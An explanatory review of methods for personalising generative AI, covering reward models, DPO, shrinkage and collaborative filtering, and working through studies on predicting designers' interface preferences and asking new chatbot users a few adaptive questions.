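# Personalising generative AI: learning from many users' preferences in advance or adapting to one user during use

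## Comparisons, reward models and two ways to personalise

Personalising generative AI means fitting its output, whether text, images or screen layouts, to the person who will use it. Most of the systems concerned are large language models, which write by predicting one word fragment after another. Developers normally tune these models to please people in general, so a reader who wants a formal reply and one who wants a relaxed reply get the same thing.

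Developers can learn a person's taste in two ways. In offline learning, they collect choices from many people before the user arrives, and work out what most people like and which preferences tend to go together. In online adaptation, the system adjusts to one user based on feedback that user gives at sign-up or during use. Most working systems combine the two, so judging how much each contributes takes some care.

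### From comparisons to a tuned generator

Both routes usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for one request and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the user preferred that answer. Developers like comparisons because judging two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct version to copy.

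To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers assume that every output has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a choice. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same request.

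A reward model produces these scores. Lambert (2025), in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to build one. Developers take a language model and add a small component that turns its internal representation of a request and an answer into one number. For each comparison, they score both answers and compute a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin, 0.69 when the scores tie, and larger when the rejected answer scores higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the template for much later work, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model.

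A reward model only scores answers, so it has to be used with a generator that writes them. The simplest method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Alternatively, developers can train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the generator's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. Without this penalty, the generator drifts towards odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

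Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the exact solution to the objective just described, in which the best generator gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the original model produces two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the best generator produces the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as often when β is 2.

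Solving the same equation for r gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the request. This term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can train the generator directly on the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and changes them most for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to six billion parameters, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert nonetheless judges that reinforcement learning continues to prevail in practice, and the leading developers run many rounds of training with a mixture of methods.

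In their standard form, both methods fit a single r for everybody, which matters more for personalisation than the choice between them.

### What one shared score leaves out

As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a minimal example of the problem. User A prefers a formal reply to a casual one, and user B prefers the casual one. A model fitted to both users scores the two replies about equally and suits neither user.

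An uneven split is more misleading because the model appears to work. Suppose 70% of people always pick the short answer and 30% always pick the long one. The fitted gap is about 0.85 in favour of the short answer, and everyone gets short answers. Suppose instead that every person wavers, picking the short answer 70% of the time. The pooled choices and the fitted model look the same as before. Yet personalisation could raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 100% in the first case and could add nothing in the second.

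Developers can tell these two situations apart only by looking at repeated choices by the same person. This requires a rater label, an anonymous code that shows which comparisons came from the same person. With rater labels, developers can give each user their own score function, or use a shared function with a few user weights, which are numbers that describe how that user differs from the rest.

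### Four predictions of one person's choice

A system can predict what a person will choose in four broad ways. It can use the population average, treating everyone as typical of the pool. It can guess from demographic attributes such as age or education. It can combine a few answers from the person with preference correlations, which are regularities across people by which one preference predicts another. Or it can use only the person's own data.

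The evidence for personalising with demographics is weak, though they are appealing because they take users little effort to provide. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that persona variables, such as sociodemographic attributes, explain less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements on many language tasks. Even explaining 10% would reduce the typical error in predicting an individual's judgement by only about 5%, because that error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance.

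Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) put the guess to a harder test in *Beyond Demographics*. They gathered 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus a code for the individual rater. For raters already in the training data, the attributes helped a little and the individual code helped much more. For new raters, neither improved on the text alone. This was inevitable for the codes, which were not in the training data, but the attributes could have helped.

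The modest gain for known raters came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so that "a woman of this age, race and education" identified one person. The raters all lived in the United States, and the study covered only four attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fleisig and others that found demographics useful and individual codes useless. Still, before anyone trusts a prediction based on demographics, it should be tested on people the model has not seen.

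Groups can still differ clearly on average. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots in conversation. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British users under 35 and tenth among those over 54. A company could use such a gap to choose a default for an age group. But the gap doesn't show how much people of the same age differ from one another, which limits how well anyone can guess one person's preferences from their age.

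### Why correlations need an answer to work on

Correlations between preferences help predict what a new user wants only once the system has observed something about that user. For example, a person who likes short answers more than most probably also likes plain vocabulary more than most, but the system can't use this correlation until it knows something about the person's taste for short answers. Without that information, it would have to average over all the values the unknown preference might take, which gives the population mean. With no answers and no attributes, the population average is therefore the best prediction available, however large the pool and however strong the correlations in it. This situation, in which a system knows nothing yet about a user, or nothing relevant to the task, is called the cold start.

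One answer can change the prediction for a preference the user hasn't been asked about. Suppose the preferences for short answers and vocabulary are each measured on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. Before any question, the predicted score for vocabulary is 0. If the user then scores +1 on short answers, the prediction for vocabulary rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

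The uncertainty falls by less than the size of that step suggests. A correlation removes a share of the variance equal to its square, here 0.36, so 64% remains and the typical error drops from 1 to 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of the users who score +1 on short answers still like plain vocabulary less than the average person does, so the adjustment goes the wrong way for them. A correlation of 0.6 is also optimistic when answers are noisy. If half the variance in people's answers about length comes from mood or carelessness, the answers correlate with the vocabulary preference at only 0.42, and 82% of the variance in that preference remains.

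### How much weight a user's own answers deserve

Noise raises the question of how far to trust the person against the pool. Take one preference, say for humour, on a scale where the pool's average is 0. Users' true levels vary around that average with variance t². A single answer scatters around the user's own level with variance s², because moods change and some requests suit jokes better than others. After n answers, the best weight on the user's own mean is

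n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

and the pool gets the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it pulls the user's mean towards the average. The reasoning is short. The mean of n answers misses the user's true level with variance s²/n, and the pool's average misses it with variance t². The formula weights each in inverse proportion to its error.

If s² is 1 and t² is 0.1, people differ from one another much less than each person's answers vary, and ten answers get the same weight as the pool. If those ten answers average 0.8, the best prediction is 0.4. The table gives the expected squared error of each method of predicting the user's true level.

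| Answers from the user | Weight on the user's own mean | Error of the population average | Error of the user's data alone | Error of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | no prediction | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

A system that relied entirely on a single answer from the user would do ten times worse than one that ignored the user. With ten answers, using the user's data alone works as well as using the population average, and by ninety, other people's data makes little difference.

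These figures depend entirely on the ratio of s² to t², which is also the number of answers at which the user's answers and the pool's carry equal weight. If people differed as much as their answers scatter, with t² at 1, one answer would be enough to reach that point. So no single number of questions makes personalisation worthwhile in general, and the number will be lower in a study on a divisive subject than in a study on a dull one. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) includes a divisive case in its review of earlier attempts to predict individual raters. Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that using even a few of a person's own ratings of highly controversial texts significantly outperformed a general model.

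Petrova and colleagues applied the same principle to groups in their chatbot study. Their statistical model estimates one overall skill for each chatbot and adds an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, learning both together from all the data. The formula is right on average for users from the same population as the pool, but it pulls estimates for unusual users towards the centre, most strongly at the start, when the system has least evidence that they are different.

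### Two meanings of "online"

A user's answer can change different parts of a system. In the example of short answers and plain vocabulary, the estimate for one person moved from 0 to 0.6 and its variance fell from 1 to 0.64, but no model's parameters changed. The system can store such an estimate as a few numbers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* takes this approach with its method, CAPE (2026), which learns correlations offline and then updates only its estimate of the user's preferences. Placing a written note about the user in front of each request also leaves the parameters unchanged.

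The alternative is to train the model itself on the user's feedback. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, distinguish retraining all the parameters, which requires a full copy of the model for each user, from training a small add-on, or adapter, of less than 1% of the model's size. Training can in principle capture tastes that no predefined list of traits covers. The same survey warns that the model may overfit, learning accidental patterns in a small personal dataset, and may lose general abilities. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, consider even one adapter per user impractical, both because of storage and because few users supply enough data. A belief update takes little computation and can use the first answer, but it can only adjust along dimensions already learned offline.

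The word "online" has another meaning in machine learning, which can cause confusion. Rafailov and colleagues contrast preference labels that arrive online, during learning, with a fixed batch collected beforehand. Hired raters can supply the online labels, so a training run can be online in this sense without adapting to any individual user.

### From recommending items to generating them

Predicting one person's taste from other people's is much older than chatbots. The developers of Tapestry, an early system for filtering messages, coined the term "collaborative filtering" for it. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied the idea to Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards, on the assumption that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. In the paper's worked example, Ken's past ratings correlate perfectly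 with Meg's, not at all with Nan's and negatively with Lee's. Meg rates a new article high and Lee rates it low, and both ratings raise the prediction for Ken.

Ken benefits only because he has a history of ratings. Four people tried an early version, and all reported that the predictions took some time to become useful. Readers could rate under pseudonyms, which served as rater labels and let the system link one person's ratings without learning who the person was.

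Later recommenders described every user with a short list of numbers instead of searching for similar people. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, split a predicted rating into an overall average, an adjustment for the item, an adjustment for the user, and an interaction between user and item. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe rates films 0.3 lower than other people do, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before the interaction is added. To calculate the interaction, the method describes each film with perhaps 20 to 100 numbers and each user with as many weights, multiplies each number by the matching weight, and adds the results. During fitting, a penalty on large values keeps a user with few ratings close to the average, which is another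 example of shrinkage.

When Joe compares two outputs, his habit of marking everything low and the overall average both cancel out, because each affects both scores equally. His choice then depends on the difference in general quality between the outputs and on the interaction, and only the interaction can make him choose differently from the average person.

The scheme also fails for generated text. A recommender ranks existing items, which gather ratings over time. Resnick and colleagues could make no prediction for an article that nobody had read. A language model writes a new answer to each request, so there will almost never be past ratings for the answer being scored. The system therefore has to score answers by their content. Instead of numbers learnt separately for each film, it needs a function that computes reward features from any request and answer, including answers that did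 not exist when training ended.

Zollo and colleagues also conclude that the space of possible responses is far too large to explore with one user, so a system has to learn from earlier users which differences between responses are worth trying with a new one. If nothing on a recommender's list suits a user, it can only offer the nearest item. A generator can write a formal, funny, two-sentence reply that no one has asked for before, as long as its features capture formality, humour and length.

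## Generated interfaces: the choices of twenty people and eight questions to a new user

A language model can write the code for a screen, and developers already use this to make custom browser tabs and small interactive panels inside chatbots (Min et al., 2026). Like a newly written answer, a generated screen has no past ratings, and because it may serve only one request, its user has little reason to adjust the settings by hand. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two such screens a person would prefer, first from other people's choices alone and then with eight answers from that person added. They report the accuracy at both stages, so readers can see how much each source of information contributed.

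### Twenty people and 600 pairs

The researchers started from 100 descriptions of mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each description into four working screens, giving six possible pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty people with at least a year of professional experience in interface design judged every pair, marking one screen as better or much better, with no option to call a tie. This produced 12,000 comparisons with rater labels. Each person took 90 to 120 minutes, or 9 to 12 seconds per pair. At $15.55 an hour, wages for all twenty totalled roughly $470 to $620.

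On average, two of these people chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects this figure for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. An alpha of 0 means people agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

As with the short and long answers earlier, inconsistent choices could produce the same figures as a real difference in taste. If all twenty designers had identical taste and each picked the better screen in a pair 75% of the time, any two of them would agree on about 62% of pairs, as the real designers did.

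Agreement also depended on the kind of screen, reaching 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login flows, camera screens, media players and pages of terms. People also used the scale very differently. One person chose the milder option ("better") in 6% of judgements and another in 99.5%, so one designer's "much better" may mean no more than another's "better".

### Reasons for disagreeing

Thirteen of the twenty people came back to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group most evenly, 11 to 9 or closer. They wrote 1,378 short explanations, which Peng and colleagues sorted into themes with GPT-5's help. The disagreements were mainly about four trade-offs: more imagery or less, readability or visual polish, a simple screen or a complete one, and a light or a dark theme. On one screen from a Bible app, for example, half the group liked the decorative pictures and half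 preferred a plainer layout built around the task.

Designers who all cared about "hierarchy" or "cleanliness" defined and prioritised these qualities differently. Some could say little more than that one screen looked nicer. The researchers therefore decided against describing each user with a fixed list of traits.

The explanations make it less likely that the disagreement came entirely from people wavering, but they can't rule it out. Participants could see their earlier choices when they wrote the explanations, and people can usually find a reason for something they picked almost at random. Participants were free to change their choices and kept 92.7% of them, but people are likely to stand by an earlier answer when they can see it.

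### A new user as a mixture of earlier users

The method describes a new user by their resemblance to earlier users. Each earlier user gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Only the weights change when the new user answers a question. They start out equal, which amounts to using the population average.

The system then shows the new user a pair that the earlier users have already judged. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that that earlier user would have given the same answer as the new user, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. In an invented example with three earlier users, the new user chooses a dense screen over a sparse one.

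| Earlier user | Weight before | Chance of choosing the dense screen | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| Ben | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Chloe | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The new user now looks more like Ana and less like Chloe. Ben's weight is unchanged because he was equally likely to choose either option in this pair.

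To choose the question, the system calculates the information gain of every available pair, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user. In the example, choosing the dense screen reduces uncertainty about whom the new user resembles from 1.585 bits to 1.400. Choosing the sparse screen would have made a resemblance to Chloe more likely and reduced uncertainty by the same amount, so the information gain is 0.185 bits. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were all equally likely to choose the dense screen, the gain would be zero, even if all three strongly preferred it. The system recalculates the gains after each answer, so different users see different questions.

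Nobody in the pool has judged the new screens, so the system predicts the new user's preference from similar pairs that earlier users judged. It converts each screenshot into a list of numbers using UIClip, a model for evaluating interfaces that some of the same researchers had helped to build, plus a small layer trained on the pooled comparisons. It then finds the 100 earlier pairs that look most like the new pair, in either left-right order, and averages their labels, giving more weight to closer matches and to users who resemble the new user. A label is 2 for "much better" and 1 for "better", with a minus sign when the person preferred the right-hand screen.

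Suppose that on the most similar earlier pair Ana gave +2, Ben −1 and Chloe −2. With equal weights the average is −0.33, so the system predicts the right-hand screen. With the updated weights the average is 0.533 × 2 − 0.333 × 1 − 0.133 × 2 = 0.47, so the prediction switches to the left. The real system changes the weights less because it uses a setting called a temperature, here 2, which in this example amounts to taking the square root of each probability in the table. Ana's weight would then rise only to 0.44 and the average would be 0.09, which only barely favours the left-hand screen.

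This form of online adaptation takes a user only a minute or two, if they answer the eight questions at the designers' pace. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues take a related approach in *PIPE*, describing each user of an image generator as a linear combination of a few base user types.

The mixture cannot give an earlier user a negative weight, so if a new user consistently chooses the opposite of Chloe, the most it can do is ignore her choices. GroupLens, the early recommender, could use a reader with opposite tastes as evidence. A designer who often says "much better" also has up to twice the influence of one who never does, even if their preferences are no stronger. Finally, the questions work because all the earlier users judged the same pairs, which real users with their own requests would not do.

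### What eight answers added

For the offline test, each of the twenty designers took a turn as the new user, with the other nineteen as the pool. The system could ask about the 360 training pairs, and it got each answer by looking up what the designer had already chosen. The researchers then tested it on 120 pairs made from 20 descriptions not used in training.

The system predicted 61.12% of choices correctly with no questions and 62.05% after eight. The pretrained UIClip evaluator predicted 56.46% correctly, and the strongest baseline 59.80%. The baselines included retraining the evaluator on the user's answers, fitting a new user's weights as a recommender system would, and giving the answers to GPT-5.2.

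Guessing would score 50%, so pooled data supplied 11.12 of the final 12.05 points above chance, or 92%. Part of the 4.66-point lead over UIClip probably comes from seeing examples of AI-generated screens rather than from knowledge about people, because UIClip had learned mainly from web pages with deliberately added flaws.

The answers raised accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, which is about one more correct prediction out of 120 for each user, or about 22 more out of 2,400 across all twenty users. Peng and colleagues call the improvement modest and give no margin of error.

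For one user, the margin of error would be larger than the gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that gets half of a 164-question test right, and the same formula gives 4.4 points for 62% accuracy on 120 pairs. Pooling all the users reduces the error, and so does testing the system on the same pairs before and after the questions, because only the predictions that changed matter. A net difference of 22 would arise by chance about one time in twenty if 5% of the 2,400 predictions changed, and about one time in three if 20% did.

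Even these odds are too favourable, because they are calculated as if the predictions were independent. All twenty users faced the same 120 pairs, and the six pairs for each description reuse the same four screens, so one misjudged screen can cause many errors. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, cites work on the similar problem of sampling the same question repeatedly, where correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. The answers may well have helped a little, but the offline test alone can't establish that they did.

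### People or unseen screens

Even after eight questions the system got 38% of choices wrong. Some of those errors came from misjudging what designers in general would think of a new screen, and others from individuals who disagreed with the majority. The reported majority figures allow a rough split. An individual's choice matched the majority in 66.9% of weak choices and 77.7% of strong ones. Weak choices made up 75.54% of the total, so the overall match is

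0.7554 × 66.9% + 0.2446 × 77.7% ≈ 69.5%

Someone who knew how the group had voted on every test pair, but nothing about the individual, would therefore predict the individual's choice correctly about 69.5% of the time. This figure is slightly too high if the majority includes the individual's own vote. Without asking questions, the system scored 8.4 points lower because it had not seen the screens. More pooled data or a better way of comparing screenshots could narrow that gap. The other 30.5 points of error are choices that went against the majority, which only knowledge of the individual could predict.

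How much of the 30.5 points can be recovered depends on how often people contradict themselves. A blind retest would measure this, but the closest one available used text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight.

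A person who picks their usual option 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If designers were as changeable as this, no system could predict more than 80% of their choices, and stable personal taste would account for about 10.5 percentage points of the error. A new user's answers to eight questions removed 0.93 of those 10.5 points.

The estimate could be too high or too low. People in the text study could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change and made them look less consistent. But most of their original preferences were strong, whereas three-quarters of the designers' choices were weak. Reweighting the repeat rates for strong and weak preferences to match the designers' mix gives 62%, which is as often as two different designers agree. If that figure were right, personal taste would explain none of the disagreement between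 designers.

An earlier experiment on the same 12,000 comparisons makes it unlikely that the designers all had the same taste and differed only by wavering. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) trained a separate version of UIClip for each designer on 360 of that designer's own comparisons, and another version on all 7,200. The personal models predicted 60.16% of their owners' choices and the pooled model 57.45%. If the designers had shared one taste, the pooled model should have predicted better, because it had twenty times as much data. The personal models' advantage depended on training with the strength of each preference, however. Personal models trained only on which screen won scored 57.24%.

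The 2026 system did about as well as those personal models before the new user had answered any questions. The comparison is rough, because the unmodified UIClip evaluator scored 55.07% in the earlier paper and 56.46% in the later one, a difference larger than the gain from eight questions. Still, a better way of using other people's choices seems to have helped about as much as 360 of the user's own answers.

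Personal data improved predictions more for images than for interfaces. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the choices of 631 people who had each compared at least 61 pairs of generated images, with 50 pairs per person set aside for testing. Giving each person their own weights on 50 visual dimensions, instead of one shared set, raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points. The gain was at least 5.5 points even among people with only 11 to 20 training comparisons, not many more than the eight questions put to a new interface user. These people weren't strictly new users, since their comparisons also helped to train the shared part of the model. But the result suggests that asking too few questions isn't the only reason for the small gain for interfaces. The twenty trained designers may differ less from one another than users of an image generator do, or a mixture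 of nineteen people's preferences may describe the twentieth poorly.

### A live test with twelve designers

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the method produces screens people like better. Twelve new designers described their taste in a few sentences (median length 28 words) and judged eight pairs chosen for their information gain. GPT-5.2 then generated screens for 20 new requests, and each designer compared the results of four procedures without being told which was which. Two of the procedures selected from the same 16 candidates, one using GPT-5.2 and the other using the preference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a procedure won.

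| Procedure | Written profile | Pooled comparisons | Eight answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 generates one screen | no | no | no | 41.25% |
| GPT-5.2 generates with the profile | yes | no | no | 47.5% |
| The same, and GPT-5.2 picks from 16 | yes | no | no | 50.9% |
| The same, and the preference model picks from 16 | yes | yes | yes | 60.35% |

The preference model came first in 96.8% of the runs when the researchers repeatedly redrew the group of participants at random, but it beat the GPT-5.2 judge on only 12 of the 20 requests. The two chose the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases, while random picks from the 16 screens would have matched in about 15.

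The researchers conclude that eight comparisons were enough for their method to beat the alternatives. But no procedure used the pooled comparisons without the eight answers, so the method's 9.45-point lead over the GPT-5.2 judge could come from those answers, from what the model had learned about good screens from twenty earlier designers, or from both.

A rough calculation suggests that having many screens to choose from helped more than adapting to the user did. It assumes that the model's scores and the user's opinions of the screens both follow bell curves. Before any questions, the model ordered 61.12% of random pairs correctly offline. At that accuracy, its favourite of 16 screens would beat another of the 16, drawn at random, about 68% of the time. For the adapted model, which ordered 62.05% of pairs correctly, the figure would be about 69%. Even a weak predictor is therefore useful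 when it can choose from many candidates, and adapting it added little. Offline accuracy is an imperfect guide, as the researchers point out, because reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different results when they select outputs.

A fifth procedure, in which the same model chose with equal weights on all the earlier users, could have settled the question. The 16 candidates already existed, so the designers would only have had to make more comparisons, at most 200 each instead of 120.

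## Preference correlations and five adaptive questions

An experiment with chatbots compares pooled data with and without the user's own answers, which the live test with designers did not do. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CAPE, the questioning method mentioned earlier, which they first called Pep. CAPE asks each new user five questions and uses preference correlations to guess the preferences it hasn't asked about. The most useful comparison is with a method that asks nothing and treats every user as average. Both methods learn from the same earlier users, so the gap between their scores shows what the questions add. The experiment's main weakness is that language models played all the users.

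### When asking makes answers worse

The test material comes from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a chatbot has to find out how a person wants something explained. Language models invented 100 people for it, each with an age, a job, hobbies and a personality, and then wrote down how each would like the answer to a particular problem. One of these people is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi, who wants pictures and gardening analogies in the solution to a maths problem about a school party.

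Each of 21 chatbots answered in three conditions: with no information about the user, after a conversation in which it could ask up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences. GPT-4.1 graded how well each answer matched each preference, and the researchers averaged the grades, giving more weight to preferences that mattered more to the user. They then rescaled the average so that 0 is the chatbot's score with no information and 100 is its score with the full list.

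Asking questions produced a worse match than not asking in 61 of the 210 combinations of chatbot and subject (29%). No combination scored above 40.3. Bose and colleagues describe the 29% as a share of questioning attempts, but each combination averages many conversations, so the share of individual attempts that worsened the match could be higher or lower.

The chatbots asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and some of those were irrelevant to the user's preferences. In one conversation, about a problem in which a character called Remy retakes a test, Gemini 1.5 Flash asked what kind of test it was and what score Remy wanted. Neither question was about the user, who wanted precise definitions and cited authorities, and the match with the user's preferences fell from 3.71 to 3.24 out of 5. These chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may question people better.

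When Li and colleagues made the chatbots ask a fixed number of questions, asking more worsened the match in mathematics and science but improved it in social reasoning. Personalising also reduced accuracy. The chatbots solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions, so most of the loss came from adapting the explanation.

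### Predicting a whole profile from a few answers

CAPE describes a user with a preference profile, which rates each criterion the user cares about from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer). One invented user, a Polish maker of stringed instruments, is reading about a psychiatric diagnosis. He wants the explanation to group symptoms into patterns (5) and to let him go at his own pace (5).

Each problem has 20 to 30 possible criteria, and CAPE considers only the 15 most relevant. A typical user cares about only two to four. If a user cares about three of the 15 and a system asks about five at random, it will find one of the three on average, and about 26% of the time it will find none. Five answers are therefore of little use unless the system can also infer something from them about the other ten criteria.

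To connect the criteria, the method assumes that a variable z summarises the user. For anyone with a given z, the criteria are independent:

P(profile | z, task) = the product, over all criteria c, of P(v_c | z, task)

Here v_c is the user's value for criterion c. These values are correlated only because they all depend on z. If people who like humour tend to dislike formal definitions, an answer about humour changes the estimate of z, which changes the prediction for formal definitions and every other criterion. Such inferences can also reveal things a user chose not to disclose, which raises a privacy issue.

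Bose and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, z is one of a few user types. The system starts with each type's share of the population and updates the shares the same way the interface system updated its weights on earlier designers.

The second version, Bayesian linear regression, predicts each criterion from the answers so far:

v_c = β_c · z + noise

In this version z is observed. It records which of the other 14 criteria the user has answered and what they said, using two numbers for each, or 28 in total. With a constant, each criterion needs 29 weights, β_c, which the system learns offline along with each weight's uncertainty. With about 400 criteria, the whole model has about 12,000 weights, compared with 8 billion parameters in the language models it was tested against. The regression beat the user types in every subject and produced the main results. After the fifth answer,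 CAPE passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

### An example with two types of user

The version with user types is easier to work through by hand. Suppose half the people who ask a medical chatbot about a symptom are worried patients and half are medical students. The table shows what share of each type wants each quality in an answer.

| Quality | Worried patients | Medical students | All users |
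|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| A short answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain words | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The system can ask about reassurance or about length. Asking about length has zero information gain about the user's type, because both types want short answers equally often. A rule that always asks about the most uncertain criterion would still choose length, because that answer is harder to predict.

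Before the system asks anything, its uncertainty about the user's type is 1 bit. It would fall to 0.68 bits if the user wanted reassurance and to 0.50 if they didn't, or 0.60 on average. The information gain is therefore 0.40 bits, and the system asks about reassurance.

Suppose the user says yes. The probability that this is a worried patient rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The system never asked about plain words, but its prediction that the user wants them rises from 55% to

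0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 30% ≈ 71%

If the user had said no, the prediction would have dropped to 36%. Across both answers, asking one question lets the system correctly guess whether a user prefers plain words for 68% of users, up from 55%. Knowing each user's type for certain would raise this to 75%, so later questions can add at most seven points.

Information gain doesn't measure how much harm could come from not asking a question. Bose and colleagues introduce their problem with the example of a pregnant woman who asks about a headache and doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the fetus. If 1% of users are pregnant, a question about pregnancy can yield at most 0.08 bits, a fifth of what the question about reassurance yields. A system that chose questions by information gain alone would ask about pregnancy last or not at all, so a medical chatbot would need a fixed rule to ask such questions.

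### What the five questions added

The experiment covered medical exam questions, competition mathematics, social situations and common sense, with 100 problems in each subject and 50 simulated users for each problem. To make the test harder, Bose and colleagues removed criteria that came up in 10% or more of the problems. They trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the rest. Because they split the data by problem, some simulated users in the test set may also have appeared in training.

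Three of the competitors used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. One was simply instructed to ask good questions. Another, CollabLLM, was trained in helpful conversation. The third learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning on simulated users, with a single score for the final response as its reward. The table gives each method's score on a scale where 0% is the score of a response written with no information about preferences and 100% is the oracle score, achieved with the user's true profile.

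| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

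With no questions, the population average reached 75.5% of the oracle score, and five questions raised this to 80.8%. Pooled data alone therefore supplied about 93% of CAPE's improvement over a generic response. The share was 92% in the interface study, but that figure is based on correct predictions and this one on a language model's grades. The questions closed about a fifth of the remaining gap to the oracle. Repeated trials of the same method varied by only one or two points, so the gain from questions is unlikely to be chance, at least for these simulated users.

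The population average may work well partly because of how the language models wrote the profiles. Of the Hanoi flower arranger's 23 preferences, 19 have a value of 4 or 5. If most people want a lot of most things, a response that provides a lot of everything will suit them, whichever few criteria they care about. In a population split evenly between 1s and 5s, the average would be a poor guide and questions would help more. The 93% may therefore not hold for other sets of users.

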